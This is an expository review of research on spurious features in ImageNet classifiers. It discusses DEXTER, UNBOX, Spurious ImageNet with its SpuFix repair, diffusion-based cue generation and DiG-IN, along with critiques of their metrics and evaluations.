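Human raters gave the four reports between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 for identifying the presence or absence of gender bias. But they knew from the question whether the classifier had been trained with a gender bias, so they only had to judge whether the report agreed. It would be a better test to give people the reports in random order and ask them which classifier was biased.

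The researchers also compared each report with one that the same pipeline wrote from real training images. The similarity scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Since the same model wrote both reports to the same template, they would probably be similar even if their findings differed. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the similarity between reports on the biased and the balanced classifier.

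Carnemolla and colleagues also used the reports to compare four ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, which has a very different design from a ResNet. "Baseball player" came out as biased for all four, which they take as a sign that the bias comes from the dataset. "Lion" came out as unbiased for all four, and "jeep" as biased for the ordinary ResNet-50 but not for the robust one, so the pipeline doesn't return the same verdict for every class and classifier. Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same generator made all the images and the same language model produced all the verdicts.

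### How data-free is it?

Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER data-free because it needs the classifier but none of its training images. However, BERT, CLIP, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT all learned from large datasets, and any of them could introduce an association that the classifier lacks. If Stable Diffusion nearly always draws a howler monkey in a forest, the captions will mention a forest whether or not the classifier uses it.

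DEXTER tested for this in two ways. First, it replaced the random starting target with a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score hardly changed, at 76.8 compared with 75.4, so the search does not get stuck on a bad first word. But this test can't detect the associations in BERT and Stable Diffusion, because they were the same in both conditions.

In the second test, another ChatGPT model extracted visual cues from each report, and the researchers added them to the class name in the prompt. The prompt for "snorkel", for example, became "a picture of a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks". The average score over the 30 classes rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7.4 to 25.2 points. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed at 100, and three got worse. "Rifle" fell the most, from 85 to 68, and its cues included "individuals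 in dark clothing".

This is good evidence that the reports often contain something useful, but the scores may have risen because the classifier uses the added cue or because the cue helps Stable Diffusion draw the right object. "Puck" rose from 0 to 79 when the prompt mentioned ice hockey, which both adds a rink to the image and specifies the kind of puck to draw. "Miniskirt" rose from 19 to 100 with "women wearing miniskirts", which hardly names a cue. Every prompt kept the class name, so the test does not show that any of these cues is sufficient without the object. Adding cues from other classes' reports would at least show whether any extra detail raises the score.

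### What words leave out

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, studies these 30 classes using only the classifier's output probabilities, whereas DEXTER also needs the classifier's weights to compute gradients. UNBOX replaces the gradient with two language-model agents. One suggests changes to the prompt based on whether the class probability went up or down, and the other rewrites the prompt. UNBOX also uses a different image generator from DEXTER, FLUX.1.

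UNBOX gives some independent support for the "snorkel" cue. It found that a ResNet-50 often responded to water, waves or marine animals instead of the snorkel itself. For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible. DEXTER's report on the robust ResNet-50 named "grid layouts with framed artworks" as a cue for the same class. Adding this phrase and "black-and-white imagery" to the prompt raised the score from 6 to 57, perhaps because rows of frames look like rows of keys. If so, the report described a real cue in the images badly.

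The *UNBOX* paper also compares DEXTER's words with frequent keywords from captions of the training images. On an ordinary ResNet-50, DEXTER's words scored 0.49 for similarity, UNBOX's 0.63 and random words 0.03. The caption keywords include the object's usual surroundings as well as the object, so naming a cue should not in itself lower the score. DEXTER's words are somewhat related to the training images, but they miss a good deal.

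Searching in words limits both methods. Howler monkeys in ImageNet often appear among dense leaves, and Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX failed on this class because the subtle textures and shapes are hard to put into words. Changing the prompt then barely changes the probability, so the search has no signal to guide it.

Both methods are also slow. On three H100 graphics processors, DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class to find a prompt, then about 15 seconds to generate 100 images and write the report. At that rate, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. UNBOX takes about 15 seconds per step on two H100s and allows up to 1,000 steps, so a difficult class can take over four hours.

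## Spurious ImageNet: photographs of the cue without the object

DiffExplainer and DEXTER test a classifier on generated images, so they do not show whether it would make the same mistake on an ordinary photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues at the Tübingen AI Center tested this by using a classifier's features to find cues in ImageNet, then collecting real photographs that show a cue without its object. They released the work as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2023.

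### Two ways for a cue to take over a label

The Spurious ImageNet paper defines harmful spurious features using sets. Let C(k) be all images that show an object of class k, and S all images that show a cue s, such as a bird feeder. The cue is correlated with the class if some images show both and others show only the cue. This condition is weak, since almost any two things appear together in some photograph, so the paper also states informally that the cue must occur frequently with the object.

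In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier should predict class k only for images in C(k), but it predicts k for images in C(k) ∪ S, where S contains images of the cue alone. For example, it labels a picture of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves as "koala".

A *spurious shared feature* is a cue that appears with two classes, k and l, but more often in the training photographs of k. The classifier then predicts k for images in C(l) ∩ S, which show an object of class l with the cue. In ImageNet, for example, water jets appear in both "fireboat" and "fountain" photographs, but more often in "fireboat", so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

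Fountains are in the ImageNet test set, so mistaking them for fireboats lowers a classifier's accuracy, while a class extension can leave it unchanged. The same cue can cause both errors. Classifiers label some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bees are clearly visible.

### Splitting a class score into components

To find such cues, the researchers take apart the sum that produces a class score. The contribution of feature j to class k is

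ψ(k,j) = w(k,j) · φ(j)

Every picture has a list of 2,048 such contributions to "hummingbird". Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a collection of such lists varies most. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to the training photographs of one class at a time, in three steps:

1. They average the lists over all the class's training photographs, which gives the mean list m(k).
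2. They subtract m(k) from each photograph's list and compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of contributions varies together.
3. They compute the eigenvectors v(1), …, v(D) of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions of length one, and the eigenvalue of each measures how much the photographs vary along it.

The amount that direction l adds to the score of a picture x is

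α(l; x) = sum(v(l)) · ⟨ψ(k; x) − m(k), v(l)⟩

The second factor is a dot product, which measures how far the picture is from the class average in that direction. The first factor is the sum of the entries of v(l), and converts this distance into points of class score. If one contribution rises along a direction by as much as another falls, the sum is zero and the direction has no effect on the score. The whole score is then

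S(k) = α(1; x) + α(2; x) + … + α(D; x) + constant

where the constant is the average score of the class's own training photographs.

An invented class with only two contributions, "bird" and "feeder", shows why PCA can find a cue that a ranking by average contribution misses. Every training photograph gets 4 points from the bird, and the 15% that show a feeder get another 3 points from the feeder. The feeder's average contribution is therefore only 0.45 points, and in a real network many bird features could rank above it. In this example, the bird's contribution is the same in every photograph, so PCA finds only one direction of variation, the feeder. Along that direction, α is 2.55 for a photograph with a feeder and −0.45 for one without.

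### An image that starts from grey

The next step is to see what a component responds to. The researchers begin with a uniformly grey image g, in which every pixel value is 0.5, and search for the change δ that raises the component most:

maximise over δ: α(l; g + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

The search takes 200 steps. Its budget of 30 allows each value in a 224 by 224 pixel image to move by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is small because larger changes tend to exaggerate the feature. The search uses an adversarially robust ResNet-50 because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

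For the second component of "hummingbird", the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. The feeder did not come from the starting image, which was plain grey, whereas the photographs used for Salient ImageNet's feature attacks could already contain hints of one.

The search also uses no image generator. When DiffExplainer produces flowers for "bee", the flowers could reflect associations in the diffusion model's training data. When this search starts from grey pixels and produces a feeder, the feeder has to come from the classifier, which was trained on ImageNet. However, the images are much less realistic, and the search needs a robust classifier, so the researchers had to check separately whether ordinary classifiers use the same cues.

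The search maximises the component, not the class probability, so a high "hummingbird" probability for the finished image counts as a test result. It isn't fully independent evidence, because α is part of the class score, but DiffExplainer's automatic rule lacks this check.

### Screening a thousand classes in 13 hours

Looking at 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes would be impossible. The researchers generated images for the 128 components along which the training photographs of a class vary most, and kept the ten whose images had the highest class probability. A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six. The labeller marked the component as spurious if

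- the generated image mainly showed something that does not belong to the class,
- the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and
- the heatmaps were mostly not on the class object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

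At that speed, each component got less than five seconds. The second person reviewed only the 337 marked components, not the roughly 9,700 others, so this check could catch false alarms but not missed cues. The 322 features are probably an undercount, but they include many that the earlier search for Salient ImageNet missed. Of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues went on to test, 46 have no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet.

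### Seventy-five photographs for each cue

The researchers sorted OpenImages, a public collection of nine million pictures, by the value of α for a given cue. They first collected photographs to which four classifiers gave the same wrong label: the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary ones, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. For each class that they illustrate in detail, they checked 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust network had assigned to it. Between 77 (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car") of these did not show the object, although all four classifiers assigned them to the class.

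Many of the "hummingbird" photographs showed red flowers rather than feeders, because OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders. The generated image also showed features of red flowers, and feeders often have parts made to look like them. The researchers searched Flickr to find more photographs of feeders.

Spurious ImageNet is a larger dataset built for measurements. It covers 100 cues, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per cue. A photograph qualified if at least two of the four classifiers predicted the class and two people independently agreed that the cue was present and the object absent.

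These 7,500 images don't contain the target class, and because they are real photographs, they don't raise the usual doubts about generated images. They also avoid the problems with erasing the object from a photograph, which can leave its outline behind or cover a large part of the scene.

### Measuring reliance with the AUC

A classifier that ignores the cue should give the hummingbird class a lower probability for a photograph of a feeder than for one of a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues measure this with the AUC, or area under the curve. For each class, it compares each of the 75 cue photographs with each of the 50 validation photographs of the class. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the validation photograph has the higher probability for the class, with ties counted as half. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that can't tell the two sets apart gets 0.5. The main score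 is the mean AUC over the 100 classes.

These are the main results from 2023:

| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on the 1,000 | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

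On some classes, the robust ResNet-50 did far worse than its average. Its AUC was 0.332 for "bookshop", 0.279 for "flagpole" and 0.246 for "Band Aid", so the model usually gave these classes a higher probability on a photograph of the cue alone than on a photograph from the class.

Besides the cue, errors in the validation labels can also lower the AUC, as can a classifier that gives low probabilities to photographs that do show the object. The robust ResNet-50 labels only 57.4% of validation images correctly. A third set of photographs, with neither cue nor object, would have given a baseline. If the AUC against that set were also low, the classifier would be bad at recognizing the class in general.

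A high AUC can also be misleading, because it compares probabilities and ignores which label the classifier assigns. If the classifier gives "hummingbird" a probability of 99% for every photograph of a hummingbird and 90% for every photograph of a feeder, the AUC is a perfect 1, although every feeder is labeled "hummingbird". Something similar happened with "quill", whose cue is handwriting. The pre-trained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for the class but still gave the label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and every photograph without a puck got the label. Neuhaus and colleagues think the classifier never learned the object, because the puck is tiny or invisible in most of the training photographs and the hockey players fill the frame. The share of cue photographs that get the label would have been a simpler measure, and closer to the definition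 of a harmful spurious feature.

### Is the dataset to blame?

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that these errors come mainly from ImageNet and not from any one network. Part of their evidence comes from the training photographs in the "hummingbird" class, where they found that about 15% show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. No other class contains hummingbird feeders, so a network that treats a feeder as proof of a hummingbird never makes a training error by doing so.

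Networks with very different designs also make the same mistakes. The researchers tested 25 models trained only on the 1,000 classes, including convolutional networks and transformers, and the best had a mean AUC of 0.882. They had found the cues using a single robust ResNet-50, so the cues' effect on these models is strong evidence of a common cause.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851, while the deeper, slightly more accurate ResNet-101 scored 0.748 with the same photographs and labels. The correlation comes from ImageNet, but something else about these networks or their training affects how heavily they rely on it.

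Adding labels provides a different kind of evidence. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it corrects a network that labels a flag "flagpole". The scores in the table rise with these extra labels, as this explanation predicts. Most models then lost a little when they were fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes, which lack the extra labels, though two Swin-family transformers gained.

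However, ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many photographs, and the additional variety might help by itself. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on LAION-2B, a far larger collection of captioned images, was slightly more accurate than the one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but its mean AUC was only 0.879, compared with 0.910. This suggests that the labels matter more than the number of images. But a result for EfficientNet-B5 suggests that more photographs can help even without added classes for the cues. Its score rose from 0.829 to 0.924 with Noisy Student, a method in which a network trained on ImageNet assigns labels to 300 million further photographs for its successor to learn from.

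Separate labels do not guarantee that a model can tell the cue from the object either. Even the models with a class for flags had trouble telling flags from flagpoles, and the AUC for some classes was still as low as 0.5 after fine-tuning.

Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found one of the same classes with a different method. They painted the objects out of ImageNet photographs and looked for classes that networks could still predict. "Gondola" was among the classes most dependent on the background. In Spurious ImageNet, the cue for "gondola" is houses along a canal or river. This agreement is useful because nobody had chosen the painted-over photographs for their ability to fool a classifier.

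### How the photographs were chosen

Spurious ImageNet contains only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers used for selection got wrong. This lowers those four classifiers' scores, so comparing them with other models is not quite fair. The effect on the averages seems small. ConvNeXt-B, which was used for selection, scored 0.802, and its larger relative ConvNeXt-L, which was not, scored 0.803. The robust ResNet-50 used for selection scored 0.630, and another group's robust ResNet-50 did only slightly better, at 0.651. But related networks tend to make similar errors, so these comparisons may understate the effect.

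The selection also makes the dataset unsuitable for estimating how often a photograph of a feeder gets the label "hummingbird", because it excludes feeders that fewer than two of the classifiers labelled that way. In a small additional test, the researchers avoided this problem by collecting ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by a canal and American flags without consulting any classifier. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% would be remarkably high for a classifier with 1,000 possible labels.

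The cues all come from ImageNet. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) argues that test sets built with ImageNet-trained models may miss the correlations in CLIP's training data. A CLIP-based classifier may therefore score well on Spurious ImageNet only because it has learned different shortcuts.

### Later tests with multimodal models

More recent work on these 100 classes tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture, instead of plain classifiers. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to suggest up to 32 possible cues for each class. For every cue, an object detector ranked 5,000 ImageNet photographs from other classes by how clearly the cue appeared. The researchers then asked each model, using three wordings of the question, whether the target object was in the 50 highest-ranked and the 50 lowest-ranked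 photographs. They kept the cue for which the answers differed most between the two groups.

| Model | "Yes" with the cue | "Yes" without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, did no better than the older models. The paper describes the rate as at least 18 times higher with the cue, but its figures for Qwen3.5 give a factor of about ten.

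Two things probably inflate the first column. Choosing the strongest of many cues and measuring its effect on the same photographs exaggerates that effect, although the gaps were larger than those from a random baseline. Photographs from another class may also contain the object, since ImageNet gives each picture only one label. A picture with a feeder is more likely than most to contain an unlabelled hummingbird, in which case "yes" is the right answer. The rates cannot be compared with those for plain classifiers, because a multimodal model can answer "no".

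In a further test on Spurious ImageNet, Hosseini and colleagues told three of the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading background cues. The rate of false "yes" answers when the cue was present rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking the models to describe the picture first lowered these rates to 4.0% and 5.6%, but both models then missed more objects that were there.

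### SpuFix: cutting the cue out of the score

Because the class score is a sum of components, Neuhaus and colleagues can remove a cue's contribution without retraining the network. Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive part of every component marked as spurious:

repaired S(k) = S(k) − Σ max(α(l; x), 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components of class k. Negative values stay, because the absence of a feeder means something different from its presence.

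The invented hummingbird class shows the effect. The table assumes a bias of zero and two rival classes with scores of 0.

| Photograph | Score before | Probability | Score after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 4 | 96% | 4 | 96% |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 7 | 99.8% | 4.45 | 98% |
| Feeder, no bird | 3 | 91% | 0.45 | 44% |

SpuFix hardly changes the probability of "hummingbird" for the birds but halves it for the bare feeder. In this example, "hummingbird" is still the most probable label for the feeder, since the two competing labels get 28% each. SpuFix caps the cue's contribution at its average in the training photographs, but it can't supply a correct label that the classifier doesn't have.

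For another classifier, the researchers look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with α across the class's training photographs, and remove the positive part along that direction. This requires the training photographs but no new labels.

On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763. The score improved for 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this loss a good sign. The object is often missing from the cropped test images of classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", and a classifier can get these right only by using the cue. The gains were much smaller for stronger models. ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819, or from 0.910 to 0.913 with pre-training.

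The test favours the repair, because the researchers used α both to rank the photographs and to decide what SpuFix removes. They therefore also applied SpuFix to the 30 photographs collected without any classifier. The number given the wrong label fell from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole". The average "hummingbird" probability fell from 0.57 to 0.13. So the repair also works on some photographs that α did not select, but not all of them.

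SpuFix can remove only cues that somebody has already found. Fatima and colleagues warn more generally that current methods for reducing reliance on harmful cues do little to improve results on the worst-affected groups of images when the object's size and position change.

### Painting the cue into a picture

In an appendix, Neuhaus and colleagues used a diffusion model to add a cue to an existing photograph. At each denoising step, they steered the image towards a higher class probability and a higher α for the cue, while keeping it close to the original. In one picture, the method added graffiti and the label changed to "freight car", although no part of a freight car appeared. But the steering also raised the class probability directly, so some of the change in label may come from details other than the graffiti.

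MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, generated whole images of cues instead. They had noticed that many photographs in Spurious ImageNet fool only some classifiers, and they wanted images that fool all of them, without having to sort through large collections of photographs.

They started from DreamBooth, a method for teaching a diffusion model a particular subject from a few pictures. The prompt contains a made-up identifier, as in "a photo of a [V] flower", and training ties the identifier to the pictures. The full loss has three terms:

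L = L(LDM) + λ·L(PPL) + κ·L(SFSL)

L(LDM) is the usual loss of a latent diffusion model. Training adds random noise to a reference picture, and the loss is the squared difference between that noise and the model's prediction of it. L(PPL) is the same loss for pictures, such as ordinary flowers, that the original model generated from the prompt without the identifier. It preserves the model's ability to generate flowers in general.

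The new term, L(SFSL), measures the cosine similarity between the contributions ψ of the reference pictures and those of the ordinary generated ones, using Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of ψ. Minimising it should push the two apart, so that the model learns what distinguishes a flower that triggers "hummingbird" from one that does not. As printed, however, the formula compares a fixed photograph with an image generated in advance. Neither changes during fine-tuning, so the term can influence the model only if the features come from the model's own reconstructions of these images, which the paper does not state explicitly.

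The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each of six classes, using six photographs per class from Spurious ImageNet. They generated 75 images per class, kept all of them, and ran four classifiers on them: two versions of an ordinary ResNet-50, the robust ResNet-50 from Spurious ImageNet, and a ViT-B. The table shows the share of images that received the class label, averaged over the four classifiers.

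| Class | Cue | Photographs from Spurious ImageNet | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Feeder or red flowers | 56% | 87% |
| Freight car | Graffiti | 86% | 98% |
| Fireboat | Water jet | 61% | 82% |
| Gondola | Houses by the water | 68% | 100% |
| Flagpole | US flag | 97% | 99% |
| Koala | Plants | 46% | 63% |

Three of the four classifiers had no part in choosing the photographs in the "real photographs" column. On average, those three labeled about 44% of the photographs for the hummingbird class as "hummingbird" and 96% of those for the flagpole class as "flagpole". This supports the view that the errors are common to networks trained on ImageNet.

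The higher figures for generated images are harder to interpret. MaungMaung and colleagues selected the six reference photographs because all four classifiers had mislabelled them, then used the same four classifiers for the evaluation. Images that imitate these photographs will tend to fool the same classifiers. The new loss term also uses features from one of the four, the robust ResNet-50. Testing whether the images fool classifiers in general would require a network that was not used in the selection.

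The comparison also requires that the object is absent. Two people checked this for every photograph in Spurious ImageNet. MaungMaung and colleagues looked through the generated images by hand and describe some artefacts, but they do not report how many images contained the object. Stable Diffusion was surely trained on many pictures of Venetian canals with gondolas, so a perfect score for "gondola" is hard to interpret without that count.

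### What the new loss term added

An ablation, in which the researchers compared versions of the method, gives the average over all six classes and four classifiers:

| Version | Images with the class label |
|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 69.1% |
| DreamBooth, text encoder also trained | 91.2% |
| With the new term, κ = 0.5 | 83.6% |
| With the new term, κ = 0.8 | 93.8% |
| With the new term, κ = 1 | 88.3% |

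Ordinary DreamBooth did about as well as the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, which also average 69.1%. Training the text encoder along with the rest of the model added 22 points, which was most of the improvement. The new term added less than three points at its best setting and made the results worse at the other two. The class-by-class results use κ = 1, so they are slightly worse on average than those without the new term. MaungMaung and colleagues recommend choosing κ separately for each class, but they chose the best value by the same score they report, so this is little evidence that the term helps.

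### A red flower, but not any flower

The researchers also ran smaller experiments on the cue itself. When they changed the colour of a flower that the classifier had labelled "hummingbird", the label changed too. The classifier also labelled a red feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack redrawn in the style of the red flower, so the colour is not enough without something like the right shape.

They also used the fine-tuned model to generate images of the flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. The images that still fooled all the classifiers had blurred backgrounds in which the new place was hard to make out. Images that showed the place clearly fooled at most one classifier.

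These are a handful of examples without counts, and they have more than one possible explanation. The cue may be the whole look of a typical hummingbird photograph, with a red flower in sharp focus against a soft background. Or the flower may contribute as much as before, while the market stalls raise the scores of other classes and so lower the probability of "hummingbird". The raw class scores would distinguish the two explanations. The "hummingbird" score would fall in the first case, and in the second it would stay about the same while the others rose.

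"Flower" is too broad a name for what triggers the label. Someone who tested the classifier with yellow flowers in a busy garden might conclude that it does not rely on flowers.

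## DiG-IN and DASH: using a second model to keep the object out

MaungMaung and colleagues had to check their generated images by eye because nothing in their method kept the object out. DiffExplainer doesn't exclude the object either. Its search often produces only the cue, but an image that also contained the object would satisfy the loss just as well. One way to exclude the object is to add a second model that recognises it and search for images that score high with the model under study and low with the second.

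*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) did this with two image classifiers. All three authors had worked on Spurious ImageNet, and they published the final version of the method in 2024.

### Searching through the whole diffusion process

DiffExplainer adjusts one vector in the prompt and draws new noise in every round. DiG-IN works on a single image and adjusts nearly everything that goes into the diffusion model: the starting noise, the encoded prompt and the null text, which is the encoding of an empty prompt. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt's encoding C and once with the null text ∅. It then exaggerates the difference, so that the image follows the prompt more closely:

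prediction = ε(C) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

The strength w is 3 in these experiments. Each of the 25 denoising steps has its own copy of C and ∅, and the search can change each copy separately. The sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so these inputs determine the image, and the gradient of any loss on the finished image can pass back to all of them.

The search starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a [class name]" and runs for only 15 rounds. The first image usually shows the object, so if the last one doesn't, the search has removed it.

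This gives the search about three million adjustable numbers, nearly four times the number of pixel values in the image. In principle, that is enough to hide a meaningless pixel pattern in a realistic picture. Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model mostly prevents this. They also compute the loss on 16 random crops of the image with a little noise added, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values would not work on all of them.

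Each DiG-IN search produces one image, whereas a good soft prompt from DiffExplainer can produce any number. So a single DiG-IN result needs support from other images.

### Subtracting a second classifier

To find images on which two classifiers f and g disagree about a class y, the search uses the difference between their probabilities:

maximise P(y; x) under f − P(y; x) under g

The invented dog sled example from earlier shows why this can keep the object out of the image. Here f is the biased classifier, which relies on snow, and g is the careful one.

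| Image | Biased classifier | Careful classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sled in a snow scene | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Snow scene, no sled | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Sled, no snow scene | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |

An optimiser that perfectly maximised the biased classifier's output alone would return the sled in the snow, which would hide the bias. It would return the empty snow scene if it instead maximised the difference between the two models' outputs.

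This works only if the second classifier does not share the bias. If g also gave the empty snow scene a probability of 0.80, the difference would be zero and the search would favor other images. Neuhaus and colleagues found that 25 networks trained on ImageNet rely on many of the same cues, so comparing two of them will tend to miss the biases that come from the dataset.

A low score from the second classifier doesn't guarantee that the object is missing, either. Augustin and colleagues compared an adversarially robust vision transformer with an ordinary one of the same size, on classes such as "koala" and "brown bear". The search kept the animals but gave them smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. On the eight images they show, the robust network gave the right class a probability between 0.66 and 0.92, while the ordinary network gave it at most 0.06. The animals were still clearly visible, but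 the images lacked the texture the ordinary network relied on.

### A waffle is not a waffle iron

The clearest class-absent images came from a comparison between CLIP and ConvNeXt-B, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. CLIP can act as a classifier without any training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes the picture and each class name as vectors of length one, and the score of a class is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of the two:

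S(k) = ⟨encoding of the picture, encoding of the name of class k⟩

This is the same kind of weighted sum of features that an ordinary classifier's last layer computes. Here, the weights come from the encoding of the class name and were not fitted to photographs of the class for this task.

For each of four classes, Augustin and colleagues searched for generated images that CLIP assigned to the class and ConvNeXt-B did not. They then used queries such as "an image of a waffle" to look for similar photographs in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. The table gives both models' probabilities for the two generated images and two photographs that they show for each class.

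| Class | What the images showed | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00 / 0.01 and 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.18 and 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | 1.00 / 0.00 and 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.92 / 0.04 | 0.94 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.07 |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in outer space | 1.00 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 and 0.40 / 0.00 |

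Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with a version of CLIP, so it might misinterpret "space bar" in the same way as the classifier. The real photographs matter because the classifier's mistakes on them cannot come from the image generator.

The photographs support some of the four cases better than others. Augustin and colleagues found many that confirmed the errors for "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon", but only a few that fitted the "space bar" pattern. ConvNeXt-B also gave some kinds of waffle a high probability of being a "waffle iron".

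With a vision transformer in place of ConvNeXt-B, the search found the same four errors, though one of the two "wooden spoon" searches reached a CLIP probability of only 0.26. The errors therefore don't depend on a peculiarity of the second classifier.

One of them also shows up in ordinary test images. ImageNet's "viaduct" class covers stone bridges with arches, and CLIP labels seven of the 50 validation photographs in that class (14%) "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues edited two misclassified photographs until the label changed to "viaduct". The edits altered the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the classes by shape instead of material.

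### When the name is to blame

All four errors fit the way CLIP uses class names. A waffle matches half of the name "waffle iron". A metal spoon on a wooden table contains both a spoon and wood, and the single vector for "wooden spoon" seems to poorly capture that the spoon itself should be made of wood. Augustin and colleagues conclude that the errors most likely come from the text embeddings.

If so, a class-absent image does not necessarily reveal a dataset-induced bias. ConvNeXt-B could learn to associate padlocks with wood from ImageNet's padlock photographs, but the zero-shot classifier was never trained on those photographs as examples of a class. Looking for tables in ImageNet's "wooden spoon" images would not explain the zero-shot classifier's mistake.

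The waffles are a less certain case because the name and the training data could both contribute. Waffles and waffle irons often appear together in both CLIP's training captions and ImageNet, and Augustin and colleagues suspect that this is why waffles also raise ConvNeXt-B's score.

Changing the class name could separate the two causes, and a zero-shot classifier needs no retraining for this. If waffles lost their high score when "waffle iron" became "hinged appliance for baking batter", the name would be the likely cause. If the score stayed high, the association between waffles and the appliance would be the better explanation.

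A comparison between two ImageNet classifiers gave a subtler result. For "goblet", the search that favoured ConvNeXt-B over a ViT-B produced empty wine glasses. ConvNeXt-B gave them "goblet" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, while the ViT-B labelled them "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong because ImageNet has no class for wine glasses. But a goblet is a drinking vessel with a foot and a stem, so many people would accept "goblet". "Red wine" is a clearer mistake, because the ViT-B applied the label to the kind of glass in which wine usually appears, even though there was no wine in it.

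### Taking the sand away from a crab

DiG-IN can also edit a real photograph instead of generating a new image. Augustin and colleagues used this on features that the workers for *Salient ImageNet* had judged spurious. The method first finds the noise and null texts that reproduce the photograph. It then searches for inputs that raise or lower one feature, while penalizing changes to the object, which a segmentation model has marked.

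Raising feature 870, which counts towards "fiddler crab", added sand to the picture and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab stayed. *Salient ImageNet*'s feature attack had pushed the same feature higher, to about 10 compared with 3 to 6 here, but its distorted images had a "fiddler crab" probability of zero.

The table gives the average class probability over the six photographs shown for each of four features, calculated from the published values.

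| Class | Original photograph | Feature raised | Feature lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Dog sled | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Gondola | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Bee | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Without the sand, the network usually fails to recognise a crab that is still there. These edits test whether the sand is necessary, not whether it is sufficient, so they don't justify Augustin and colleagues' claim that such results "strongly" suggest a harmful spurious feature. The toy classifier that requires both the animal and the grass would also fail if the grass were removed. Testing sufficiency requires showing the network a beach without a crab.

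Lowering the feature hardly affected five of the six gondola photographs, and only one fell below 0.87. Yet Neuhaus and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-50 labelled most of their canal scenes without a boat "gondola". If this feature responds to the canal-side houses in those scenes, the houses are enough to produce the label but seldom needed when the boat is visible.

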